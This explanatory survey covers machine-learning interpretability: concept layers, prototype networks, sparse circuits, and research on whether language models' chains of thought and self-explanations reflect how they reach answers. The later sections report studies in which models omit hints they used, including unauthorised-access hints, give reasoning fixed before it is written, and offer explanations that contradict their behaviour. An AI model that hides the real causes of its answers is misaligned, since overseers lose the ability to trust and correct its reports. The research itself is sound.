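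The technique builds a new classifier on top of the old network's features, though MIT News describes it as turning a vision model into one that can explain its predictions. The concepts explain only the new classifier's decisions. Its accuracy differs from the old network's by about four percentage points, so the two must disagree on at least that share of the pictures. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

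### "This looks like that"

*Prototype networks* compare parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from training. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). For each of 200 bird species it learns ten prototypes, such as the head of a particular sparrow in a training photograph. An ordinary image network first turns each patch of the new picture into a list of activations. ProtoPNet then measures the distance d between that list and the prototype's and converts it into a similarity:

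similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2 and a patch at a distance of 1 scores about 0.7. The network takes the best match score for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The explanation shows the two patches side by side, such as two heads that the network scored as similar. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same kind.

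The patches and weights do determine the answer. But "looks like" here means a small distance between activations, which need not correspond to any resemblance people can see. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues added imperceptible noise to bird photographs, and a prototype of a head then matched a bird's belly. Compressing the image files, which people barely notice, could also change the matches. A viewer who sees two brown heads will assume that colour or shape connects them, but the network may have responded to texture left by compression.

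*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can use such explanations, in studies with nearly 1,000 participants that covered two prototype networks and two heat-map methods. Participants found about 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw explanations for four possible answers, they picked the correct answer about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They also rated the similarity of two patches differently from the prototype networks. Part of the problem may be that a side-by-side comparison resembles the way a birdwatcher might justify an identification, so people accept it without being able to check the similarity it relies on.

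### Concept layers for language

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, applied concept layers to text. For a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, ChatGPT listed concepts for each class, such as "overpriced", and a program scored how well each concept fitted each review. The main classifier was built on RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 125 million parameters. Its percentage of correct answers appears below with those of the concept bottlenecks for images.

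| Task | With concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| Birds, about five concepts per decision | 73.7 | 76.7 |
| Skin lesions, about five per decision | 72.8 | 79.4 |
| Everyday photographs, about five per decision | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| Film reviews | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Reviews of businesses | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| News topics | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Encyclopaedia topics | 99.3 | 99.2 |

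In the table, accuracy with concepts is several points lower on images and almost unchanged on text, but the text results depend on a correction to the labels. ChatGPT had listed "overpriced" under negative reviews, so the correction set that concept's score to zero for every positive review, including any that complained about the price. The concept therefore partly means "this is a negative review". Similar labelling let random words identify birds, and some of the accuracy on text may also come from labels that reveal the answer. Without the correction, the model got 90.1 per cent of film reviews and 93.1 per cent of business reviews right.

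A test of the "overpriced" concept supports the same conclusion. When Sun and colleagues removed it from the model, the classification of 2,726 business reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found complaints about prices in 79 per cent of these reviews. In the other 21 per cent, the concept had influenced the classification without a clear complaint about prices in the text.

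Writing text is harder than sorting it, because no short list of concepts determines the next word. For the language model Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues used each dataset's categories as concepts (four for news) and added a set of unnamed units to carry everything else. They trained the unnamed units not to reveal the topic, so that the model could not bypass the named ones. Turning up a chosen topic then produced news text on that topic 85 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent without this training. The text became less predictable to another language model, a rough sign of lower fluency. For business reviews, the measure of unpredictability rose from 6.6 to 13.0. The topic became readable, but the unnamed units still carried most of what a sentence says.

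Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, went much further with Steerling-8B, which also has 8 billion parameters. They trained it with a concept layer from the start, using 33,732 named concepts that range from broad subjects to tone of voice. The layer divides the model's final activations, h, into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

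The next step is linear, so each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of the three contributions, and the first contribution can be split further into one number per named concept. A person can suppress a concept and see the scores change.

The sum would be exact for any set of concepts, even wrongly named ones, because the remainder is whatever the other two parts leave over. An explanation is informative only if the named concepts account for much of the score and their names fit. Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it. To check the names, they showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked how well various labels fitted. Labels written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50, but the comparison covered only 34 concepts.

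The concept layer takes up 4 per cent of the parameters. Guide Labs, the developer, trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to its release notice, *Steerling-8B* (2026). Madsen and colleagues report scores within about 10 per cent of the average for models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. In their experiments with smaller models, the penalty for adding the concept layer stayed small as the models grew. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The concepts enter after the main network has run, so they show which ideas favoured a word but not how the network arrived at those ideas. Written reasoning makes steps visible in another way, but ordinary training doesn't tie the words to the computation either.

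### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the inside of a language model readable rather than adding a readable layer at the end. At each step of training, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which a person can trace.

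The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers examined 20 simple choices between two continuations. For each choice, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected units, that could still make the choice with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model needed those units.

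One circuit, with 12 units and nine connections, determines whether a model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. Early in the model, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal forward, which selects the matching closing mark. This explanation covers every step between the input and the output.

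Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to leave out the second bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, though a person counting brackets wouldn't. Few other explanations of neural networks have been tested by predicting a mistake this way and passed.

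Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers have had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied took about a day of a researcher's time. They expect sparse models will never match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and warn that complex behaviour might have no simple description. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Other researchers look for circuits in ordinary trained models, which avoids the extra computing of sparse training but makes the circuits harder to isolate.

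### From pixels to concepts

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of concept bottlenecks, describes the concepts as "ideally" understandable to people. Even when they are, the network that computes them is as opaque as any other. "The explanation is the computation" is true of the whole additive model and of the circuit for quotation marks. For the knee X-ray, it is true only of the step from the ten concept values to the grade. If g outputs 2 for bone spurs, the doctor can see exactly how that 2 affects the grade, but not how g computed it.

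Radiologists can't describe every step by which they recognise a spur either, but they can point to it, and a colleague can look at the same place or measure the gap between the bones. An opaque step does less harm when the person using the system can check its result independently. A doctor can check joint space and a loan officer can compare "heavy debts" with the applicant's file, but a patient can't check "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and nobody can check by eye or with a ruler how similar two lists of activations are.

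Checking individual concepts may still miss a shortcut. Rudin describes a network for medical X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", which appears in images from a particular type of machine. She thinks an interpretable model would have revealed this. A list of rules that included the word would have done so, but a concept bottleneck might use the word to estimate a medical concept. The doctor would then see only the concept, usually with a believable value. To find the shortcut, the designers would have to test g, the part that estimates the concepts, on altered images or draw heat maps for it, and they would again be explaining a black box.

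## Is a language model's written reasoning the reasoning it used?

Concept layers and sparse networks make some of a network's steps readable, but only in networks built for that purpose. A language model that writes a chain of thought writes its steps in ordinary language. Those steps are transparent reasoning if they produce the answer, but otherwise they are more like reasons found after a decision has been made.

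### How text can carry a calculation

A language model can use the text it writes as scrap paper. Suppose it has to multiply 17 by 45. The network runs once for each token it writes, and it can do only a limited amount of processing in one run. To answer immediately, it would have to fit the whole multiplication into that run. If it first writes "17 × 40 = 680" and "17 × 5 = 85", both results become part of its input, and it only has to add them. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), prompting a model to think out loud improves its abilities and moves more of the relevant computation into language. Developers have also built *reasoning models*, which they train to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct final answers.

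The written steps may still not be what produced the answer. If the network learned during training that 17 × 45 is 765, the steps may have no effect on its answer. The text also records only intermediate results such as 85, not how the network computed them. A concept bottleneck model doesn't show how it computed its concepts either, but its final step receives only those concepts. A language model receives the question along with the written steps, so it can answer without using the steps.

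### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

If an answer depends on the written reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a chatbot with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each chain off after each successive sentence and had the model answer immediately. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

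In one example, a written step clearly affected the model's answer. The question says that 30 per cent of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The original chain of reasoning multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 per cent, which was one of the options. The altered chain had 20 per cent instead of 24. The model continued from that mistake and got 6 per cent, which was not an option, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

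For a set of questions, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the original chain remained. The score is the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that cutting or altering the chain never changed an answer, and higher scores mean that the answers depended more on the chain.

| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without a chain (%) | Accuracy with a chain (%) |
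|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| Completing a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain of thought changed the answer to more than 60 per cent of the algebra problems, but to fewer than 10 per cent of the questions in three sets on school science. The model could already answer nearly all of the easy science questions without writing anything. However, a gain in accuracy does not reliably show how much the answers depend on the chain. On the logic problems, the chain affected the answers considerably but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. On most tasks, the answers of larger and more capable models depended less on the chain.

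Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chains with rows of dots, which gave the network the same extra running time but no content. Accuracy didn't improve. Rewording the chains made little difference either, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the exact choice of words. However, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites later experiments in which some models did solve more problems when given meaningless filler, particularly after special training.

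These tests have the same weakness as deletion tests on photographs, because a chain of reasoning that breaks off or contains a planted error is unusual input. Even if the answer stays the same, the original step may have contributed to it. Barez and colleagues point out that networks often have several routes to the same result, and one can take over when another fails. If the answer changes, the text affects it, but the text may still leave out other influences.

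### A hint experiment from prompt to score

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves out a cause by adding a known influence to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two early chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, prompts containing example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The chains of thought gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. Similarly, in the stocking study, position influenced shoppers' choices, but the shoppers explained those choices by quality.

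In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One of their experiments went as follows:

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question. The model reasons and answers D.
2. They ask the question again, this time with invented "metadata" that lists C as the answer.
3. The model reasons again and answers C.
4. They check whether the new chain of thought says that the metadata played a part.

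The score is the share of changed answers for which the chain mentions the hint. If a hint changes the model's answer to 80 questions and 20 of those chains mention it, the score is 20/80, or 25 per cent. Questions on which the hint had no effect don't count, because the chain had no need to mention it. A model that wavers between C and D might have switched without the hint, so researchers need to check that the hint caused the changes.

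Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Some hints attributed the answer to a Stanford professor. Other, more troubling hints told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, and Claude mentioned these 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. Chains of reasoning that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When Anthropic trained Claude further on hard mathematics and coding problems, the rate rose at first but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

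Anthropic acknowledged that these quizzes were contrived and that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought. Not all reasoning models score so low. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions and six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did.

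A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets the difference as suppression. It could also come from summarising, since final answers tend to be much shorter than the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

The scores also depend on who or what judges the chains. Young used three automatic methods to judge whether chains acknowledged a hint in the same 10,276 cases, and the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that stated the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance. A ten-point difference between two models in separate studies may therefore come from the scoring methods rather than the models.

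Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short description of a network's computation leaves things out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and models mentioned hints far more often when they could write more.

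The objection is right that a chain can omit the hint and still describe other parts of the process accurately. But the hint is the one cause it has to include to explain why the model answered C and not D.

### Contradictions on ordinary questions

Few real prompts contain a planted answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts without one. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", asking each question separately ten times. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

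One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. It gave that answer in 198 of 200 runs. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the published example, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument could seem sound on its own, so a reader would need to see both to tell that the model applied a different standard to each question.

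Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, as it does here (99 per cent against 37). Across all questions of that type, the model had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points. On the question with the lower accuracy, that lean had to favour the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.49 per cent of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42 per cent. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

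The most obvious interpretation is that a question's wording biases the model towards an answer, and the chain of thought then supplies arguments for it. But different wording might also make different facts more prominent, and the chain of thought might follow from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues have not ruled this out, though they found that the models' activations partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began.

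A low rate of contradictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has learned where both places are will answer both questions correctly whatever its chains leave out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing prompts and observing what the model does. It describes further cases on ordinary prompts, including some chains that contain no false reason but leave out so much of how the model decided that a reader could not have predicted its decision.

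### When does the model settle on an answer?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, investigated how early in a chain of thought the final answer is already fixed. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final choice among four options in three ways:

- A *probe*, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted the choice from the activations so far.
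- The researchers broke off the reasoning and forced the model to answer immediately, much as Lanham and colleagues had done.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the reasoning had reached, if any.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the text reader can, the activations contain a conclusion that the text does not yet show. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. If all three predictions improve together, the text reflects the computation as it happens.

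A simple probe that looked at the activations for a single token did little better than chance, because the relevant information appears at different places in different chains. The successful version learned how much weight to give each token. The researchers trained it on chains cut off at random points so that it couldn't rely on seeing the end.

On the easier set of exam questions, which mostly require recalling a fact, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the text reader caught up only later. On the harder set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually.

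Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the text reader improved over a chain of reasoning. A value near 0 means they improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning on hard questions was less closely tied to its text than DeepSeek-R1's was.

One of the easier questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". As soon as DeepSeek-R1 had processed the question, the probe gave more than 90 per cent probability to the option the model eventually chose. The model still began its chain of thought by writing that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times.

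Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence rising to 90 per cent. At the 38th step, the chain began to discuss how the two versions differ, and the text and the probe's prediction then both changed to a new answer. This question also came from the easier set, so difficulty is only a rough guide to whether a chain contributed to the answer.

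Phrases that express second thoughts were somewhat informative. In 215 of 522 chains by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common in those chains as in the others (0.020 per step against 0.045). But they didn't reliably occur close to a change in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't assume that "wait, that's wrong" marks the moment when the answer changed.

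The word "performative" suggests pretence, which the experiment doesn't establish. Training that rewards correct answers puts little pressure on a model to stop as soon as its answer is predictable, and a person who is almost sure may also check the other options. An accurate early prediction shows that the later text seldom changed the answer, but doesn't prove that it could not have. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95 per cent confident cut the number of tokens by 68 per cent on the easier questions and preserved 97 per cent of the accuracy.

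If a bank's language model writes a page of reasoning about each loan application, that reasoning is more likely to have produced the decision in borderline cases, where the model has to weigh several facts for and against approval, than in the clearest ones.

### Do the tests measure the same thing?

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match three possible faults in a chain of thought with tests for them. The chain may justify an answer that was fixed in advance, which hint tests can reveal. It may give the network useful extra running time while the words describe something else, which researchers can detect by cutting or altering the chain. Its exact wording may also carry information that no reader would notice, in which case rewording the chain should lower the model's accuracy.

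Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness also improves its results on others. They trained three small language models to prefer whichever of their own chains of thought scored best on one measure, then checked the other measures. Four of the measures each changed the chain in a different way, by cutting it short, adding a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with filler. Training on one of these four improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on a second. If all four measured the same property, training on one should have improved the others in nearly every comparison.

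A fifth kind of measure alters the network instead of the text. Researchers make the network unlearn the knowledge that a written step expresses, then check whether its answer changes. Training networks to score well on this measure improved the text-based scores more consistently, in 24 of 30 comparisons on the first set and 23 of 25 on the second. The measures are therefore related, but a good score on one is little evidence of good scores on the others.

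Even a faithful chain of reasoning is useful only to someone who can judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues asked three language models to assess another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the other model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. They gave the right verdict (correct, partly correct or incorrect) 42 per cent of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53 per cent. In one case, all three accepted an explanation of a flaw that could not have occurred.

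### What happens when the reasoning gets shorter

Long chains of thought cost time and money, so developers train models to write less. One might expect the shorter chains to skip steps and explain less. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this with three models and three training methods. They measured simulatability. Other language models predicted the first model's answer to a new case, such as a patient whose record was identical except for a higher genetic risk, with and without reading its chain of thought on the original case. The score is

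gain = (accuracy with the chain − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are right 60 per cent of the time without the chain of thought and 72 per cent with it, the gain is 12 percentage points out of a possible 40, or 30 per cent.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training. One method shortened Olmo3-7B's chains by about 70 per cent and reduced the gain from 38.4 to about 21 per cent. Another method shortened Qwen3-8B's chains by 65 per cent, but the gain rose from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent. Changes in the gain correlated much more strongly with changes in how consistently the model answered the same question (0.87) than with changes in chain length (0.46).

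When the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patients' records, it relied almost entirely on glucose level, and its chains of thought stated this. After one kind of training, the chains still presented raised glucose as the main risk, but the model's answers no longer followed glucose level reliably, and the gain fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent.

Most shortened chains mentioned outside influences, such as a user's known opinions, about as often as before. The exceptions were chains that had been shortened very heavily. Mentioning an influence may take only a sentence, so even a short chain has room for it.

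### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to make a model interpretable. They require that its reasoning be sound, that replacing a statement with its opposite would change the conclusion, and that it disclose all the relevant causes. They expect chains of thought to fall short because language models process many things in parallel, whereas a text presents one step after another, so it can describe at most one of several routes to an answer.

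Barez and colleagues also found that, of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 treated it as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of the 42 on medicine. They want developers to keep using chain of thought but to check it, for instance by altering individual steps or the activations behind them.

This standard of faithfulness oddly requires a chain's reasoning to be sound. If a network made a bad inference and its chain recorded that inference accurately, the chain would still count as unfaithful. Yet such a chain would be the most valuable kind for a doctor or loan officer looking for mistakes. The standard also requires full disclosure, which is more than people manage when they explain their own reasoning.

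Evidence that a model's written reasoning reflects the reasoning it used comes from tasks that the model can't do without writing. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied questions that models could answer only by using a clue. When a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated reader to tell that the model was using it.

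This is compatible with Anthropic's low scores. A model can follow a note that gives the answer as C without any reasoning. A clue that takes several steps to work through is different, because the model has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, and it can keep them in the text. The same distinction may explain why chains of thought in Anthropic's study mentioned hints less often when the questions were harder. A hint is more useful on a hard question, but copying it is just as easy.

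METR's finding supports a narrower claim than the one Barez and colleagues reject, because a reader who can tell that a model used a clue may still lack a complete account of its decision. The influences that people most want to uncover may also be simple enough for a model to act on without written reasoning. For example, a chain of thought could set out a long and accurate calculation of an applicant's debts and never mention that the model counted her neighbourhood against her.

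Models also need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models depended less on their chains of thought, and Boppana and colleagues could predict larger models' answers earlier. Davies and Bearman report that in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its new model GPT-6 Astra can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any chain of thought, and that readers can detect substantially less from its chains than from those of earlier models. One model may therefore need its chain of thought to work out an answer while its successor does not, even if the two chains look the same.

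## When a model is asked why it answered, does its reply predict its behaviour?

A chain of thought comes before the answer and may help produce it. If a loan officer asks a model why it refused an applicant, the reply comes after the refusal and can't have influenced it. This self-explanation may still describe the model's criteria accurately. The officer can test it without looking inside the model by using it to predict the model's next decisions.

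### Predicting the next decision

Suppose a model says it refused an applicant because her debts were above 40 per cent of her income. If that is true, it should approve a similar applicant whose debts are 30 per cent. Someone who knows a model's real criteria should predict its next decision better than someone who knows only its last one. Researchers therefore test explanations for simulatability, which is how well they help people predict what the model will do.

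Some predictions are easy without any explanation, because similar applicants usually get the same decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses *normalized simulatability gain*, which divides the improvement in accuracy with explanations by the largest improvement possible. Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the same measure to shortened chains of thought. If a reviewer correctly predicts 70 of 100 decisions without explanations and 79 with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, meaning that the explanations removed 30 per cent of her errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative gain means that the explanations made her predictions worse.

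Mayne and colleagues wanted a measure that stays informative as models improve. Hint tests work only when a hint sways the model, and searches for contradictions work only when the model makes a mistake. Both happen less often with better models. But every model has to change its answer when the facts change enough, so there are always changes to predict.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

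Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the medical and business data, both cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features. For example, one patient might be a man in his forties with chest pain and normal blood pressure, and the other might differ only in age.

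Each of 18 models answered the first case and explained its answer. Five language models then predicted each model's answer to the second case, first without the explanation and then with it. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, removing between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors. In absolute terms, the improvement was between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

The average gain was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men, although anyone who believed its stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight ahead. Claude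 Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, with the highest rates among the smallest models. For predictions of income, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. A hidden preference about gender, which would worry an applicant or regulator, wasn't the usual cause.

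Some prediction errors are not caused by the explanations, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by running two models repeatedly. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, always predicting the most likely answer would give a gain of 77.8 per cent. Using the model's explanations gave 35.6 per cent, so most of the shortfall was not due to inconsistency.

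### People as predictors

All of these predictors were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people. GPT-4 had answered yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The 28 participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a variation of the question. They then read GPT-4's explanation and predicted again.

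The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalized gain of about 5 per cent. With 700 test questions, a difference this small could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On the same kind of task, strong language models improved by about 15 percentage points on average and weak ones by about 30. A model's yes-or-no predictions matched the participants' only about 60 per cent of the time, so these models are poor substitutes for people.

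The participants' written comments show when explanations helped. If GPT-4 had stated a criterion and the new question depended on it, people could apply it. For example, an explanation mentioned that American schools provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, which helped with a question about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. If the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, people had to guess. Persuasive details could also mislead them. To illustrate how people abandoned correct predictions, Hong and Roth describe a participant who read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous.

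Both studies found that self-explanations contain some information about what a model will do next, but that a minority of them lead readers to the wrong prediction. The studies differ on how much this information helps readers predict behaviour, possibly because they used different models, questions or readers. The large gains in both studies were found with language models, so a bank that expects its staff to predict a model's decisions from its explanations can't assume gains of that size.

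### A good prediction from a false explanation

Mayne and colleagues treat their measure as a test of faithfulness, but Hong and Roth say they do not claim that the explanations are faithful. Hong and Roth are right to be cautious, because a false explanation can predict a model's behaviour very well.

Suppose a bank's model decides applications by neighbourhood code alone but attributes its refusals to heavy debts. In the neighbourhoods it refuses, 90 per cent of applicants have heavy debts, and in the others only 10 per cent do. A reviewer who believes the explanation will predict 90 per cent of the decisions correctly, even though debts played no part in them. If she would have predicted 70 per cent correctly without it, she has gained 20 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 67 per cent, which is far above the figure for any model that Mayne and colleagues tested.

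Two applicants with the same debts but different neighbourhoods would expose the error, but such pairs may be scarce in real records. Mayne and colleagues had good reason to use real records, because invented ones had included patients with medically inconsistent details. However, real records make it hard to separate the effects of features that usually occur together.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, deliberately constructed an explanation that helped predict a classifier's answers without explaining them. They had language models predict how the classifier would label texts, for instance by the profession of the person described. They replaced the names of the professions with labels such as "Class_0" so that the predictors couldn't answer just by working out the profession themselves. They then tested an explanation that only linked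 Class_0 to the word "surgeon", with no information about how the classifier chose that label. It scored higher than all the genuine explanations based on concepts inside the classifier.

A high gain is therefore evidence that the explanations help predict the model's behaviour. It is evidence that they are faithful only to the extent that the test cases would have exposed the false explanations the model was likely to give.

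### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

An explanation might help predictors merely because it is sensible. Any competent account of why a patient probably has diabetes will mention glucose, and most models will also use glucose when judging other patients. To measure how much of the gain comes from this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same test to people, counting a report as self-knowledge only if it was more accurate than an outsider's guess.

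| Model family | Gain from its own explanations (%) | Gain from other models' explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that an observer of their inputs and outputs lacks. For most of these families, that information could have come from a chain of thought that the outside model didn't see. The Gemma models don't write a chain of thought and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

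The inference is reasonable, but an outsider could achieve roughly nine-tenths of the gain, and a model could achieve the rest without examining its decision. For example, a model that has learned to give great weight to blood pressure may draw on that belief both when it makes a diagnosis and when it explains one. Its explanation would then fit its own behaviour better than an outsider's would, even though it never examined how it reached the diagnosis.

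Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested self-knowledge more directly by asking models how they would answer hypothetical prompts. A model might have to give the second letter of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The models did poorly at first, so the researchers trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained other models on the same examples, then tested all the models on new kinds of prompt.

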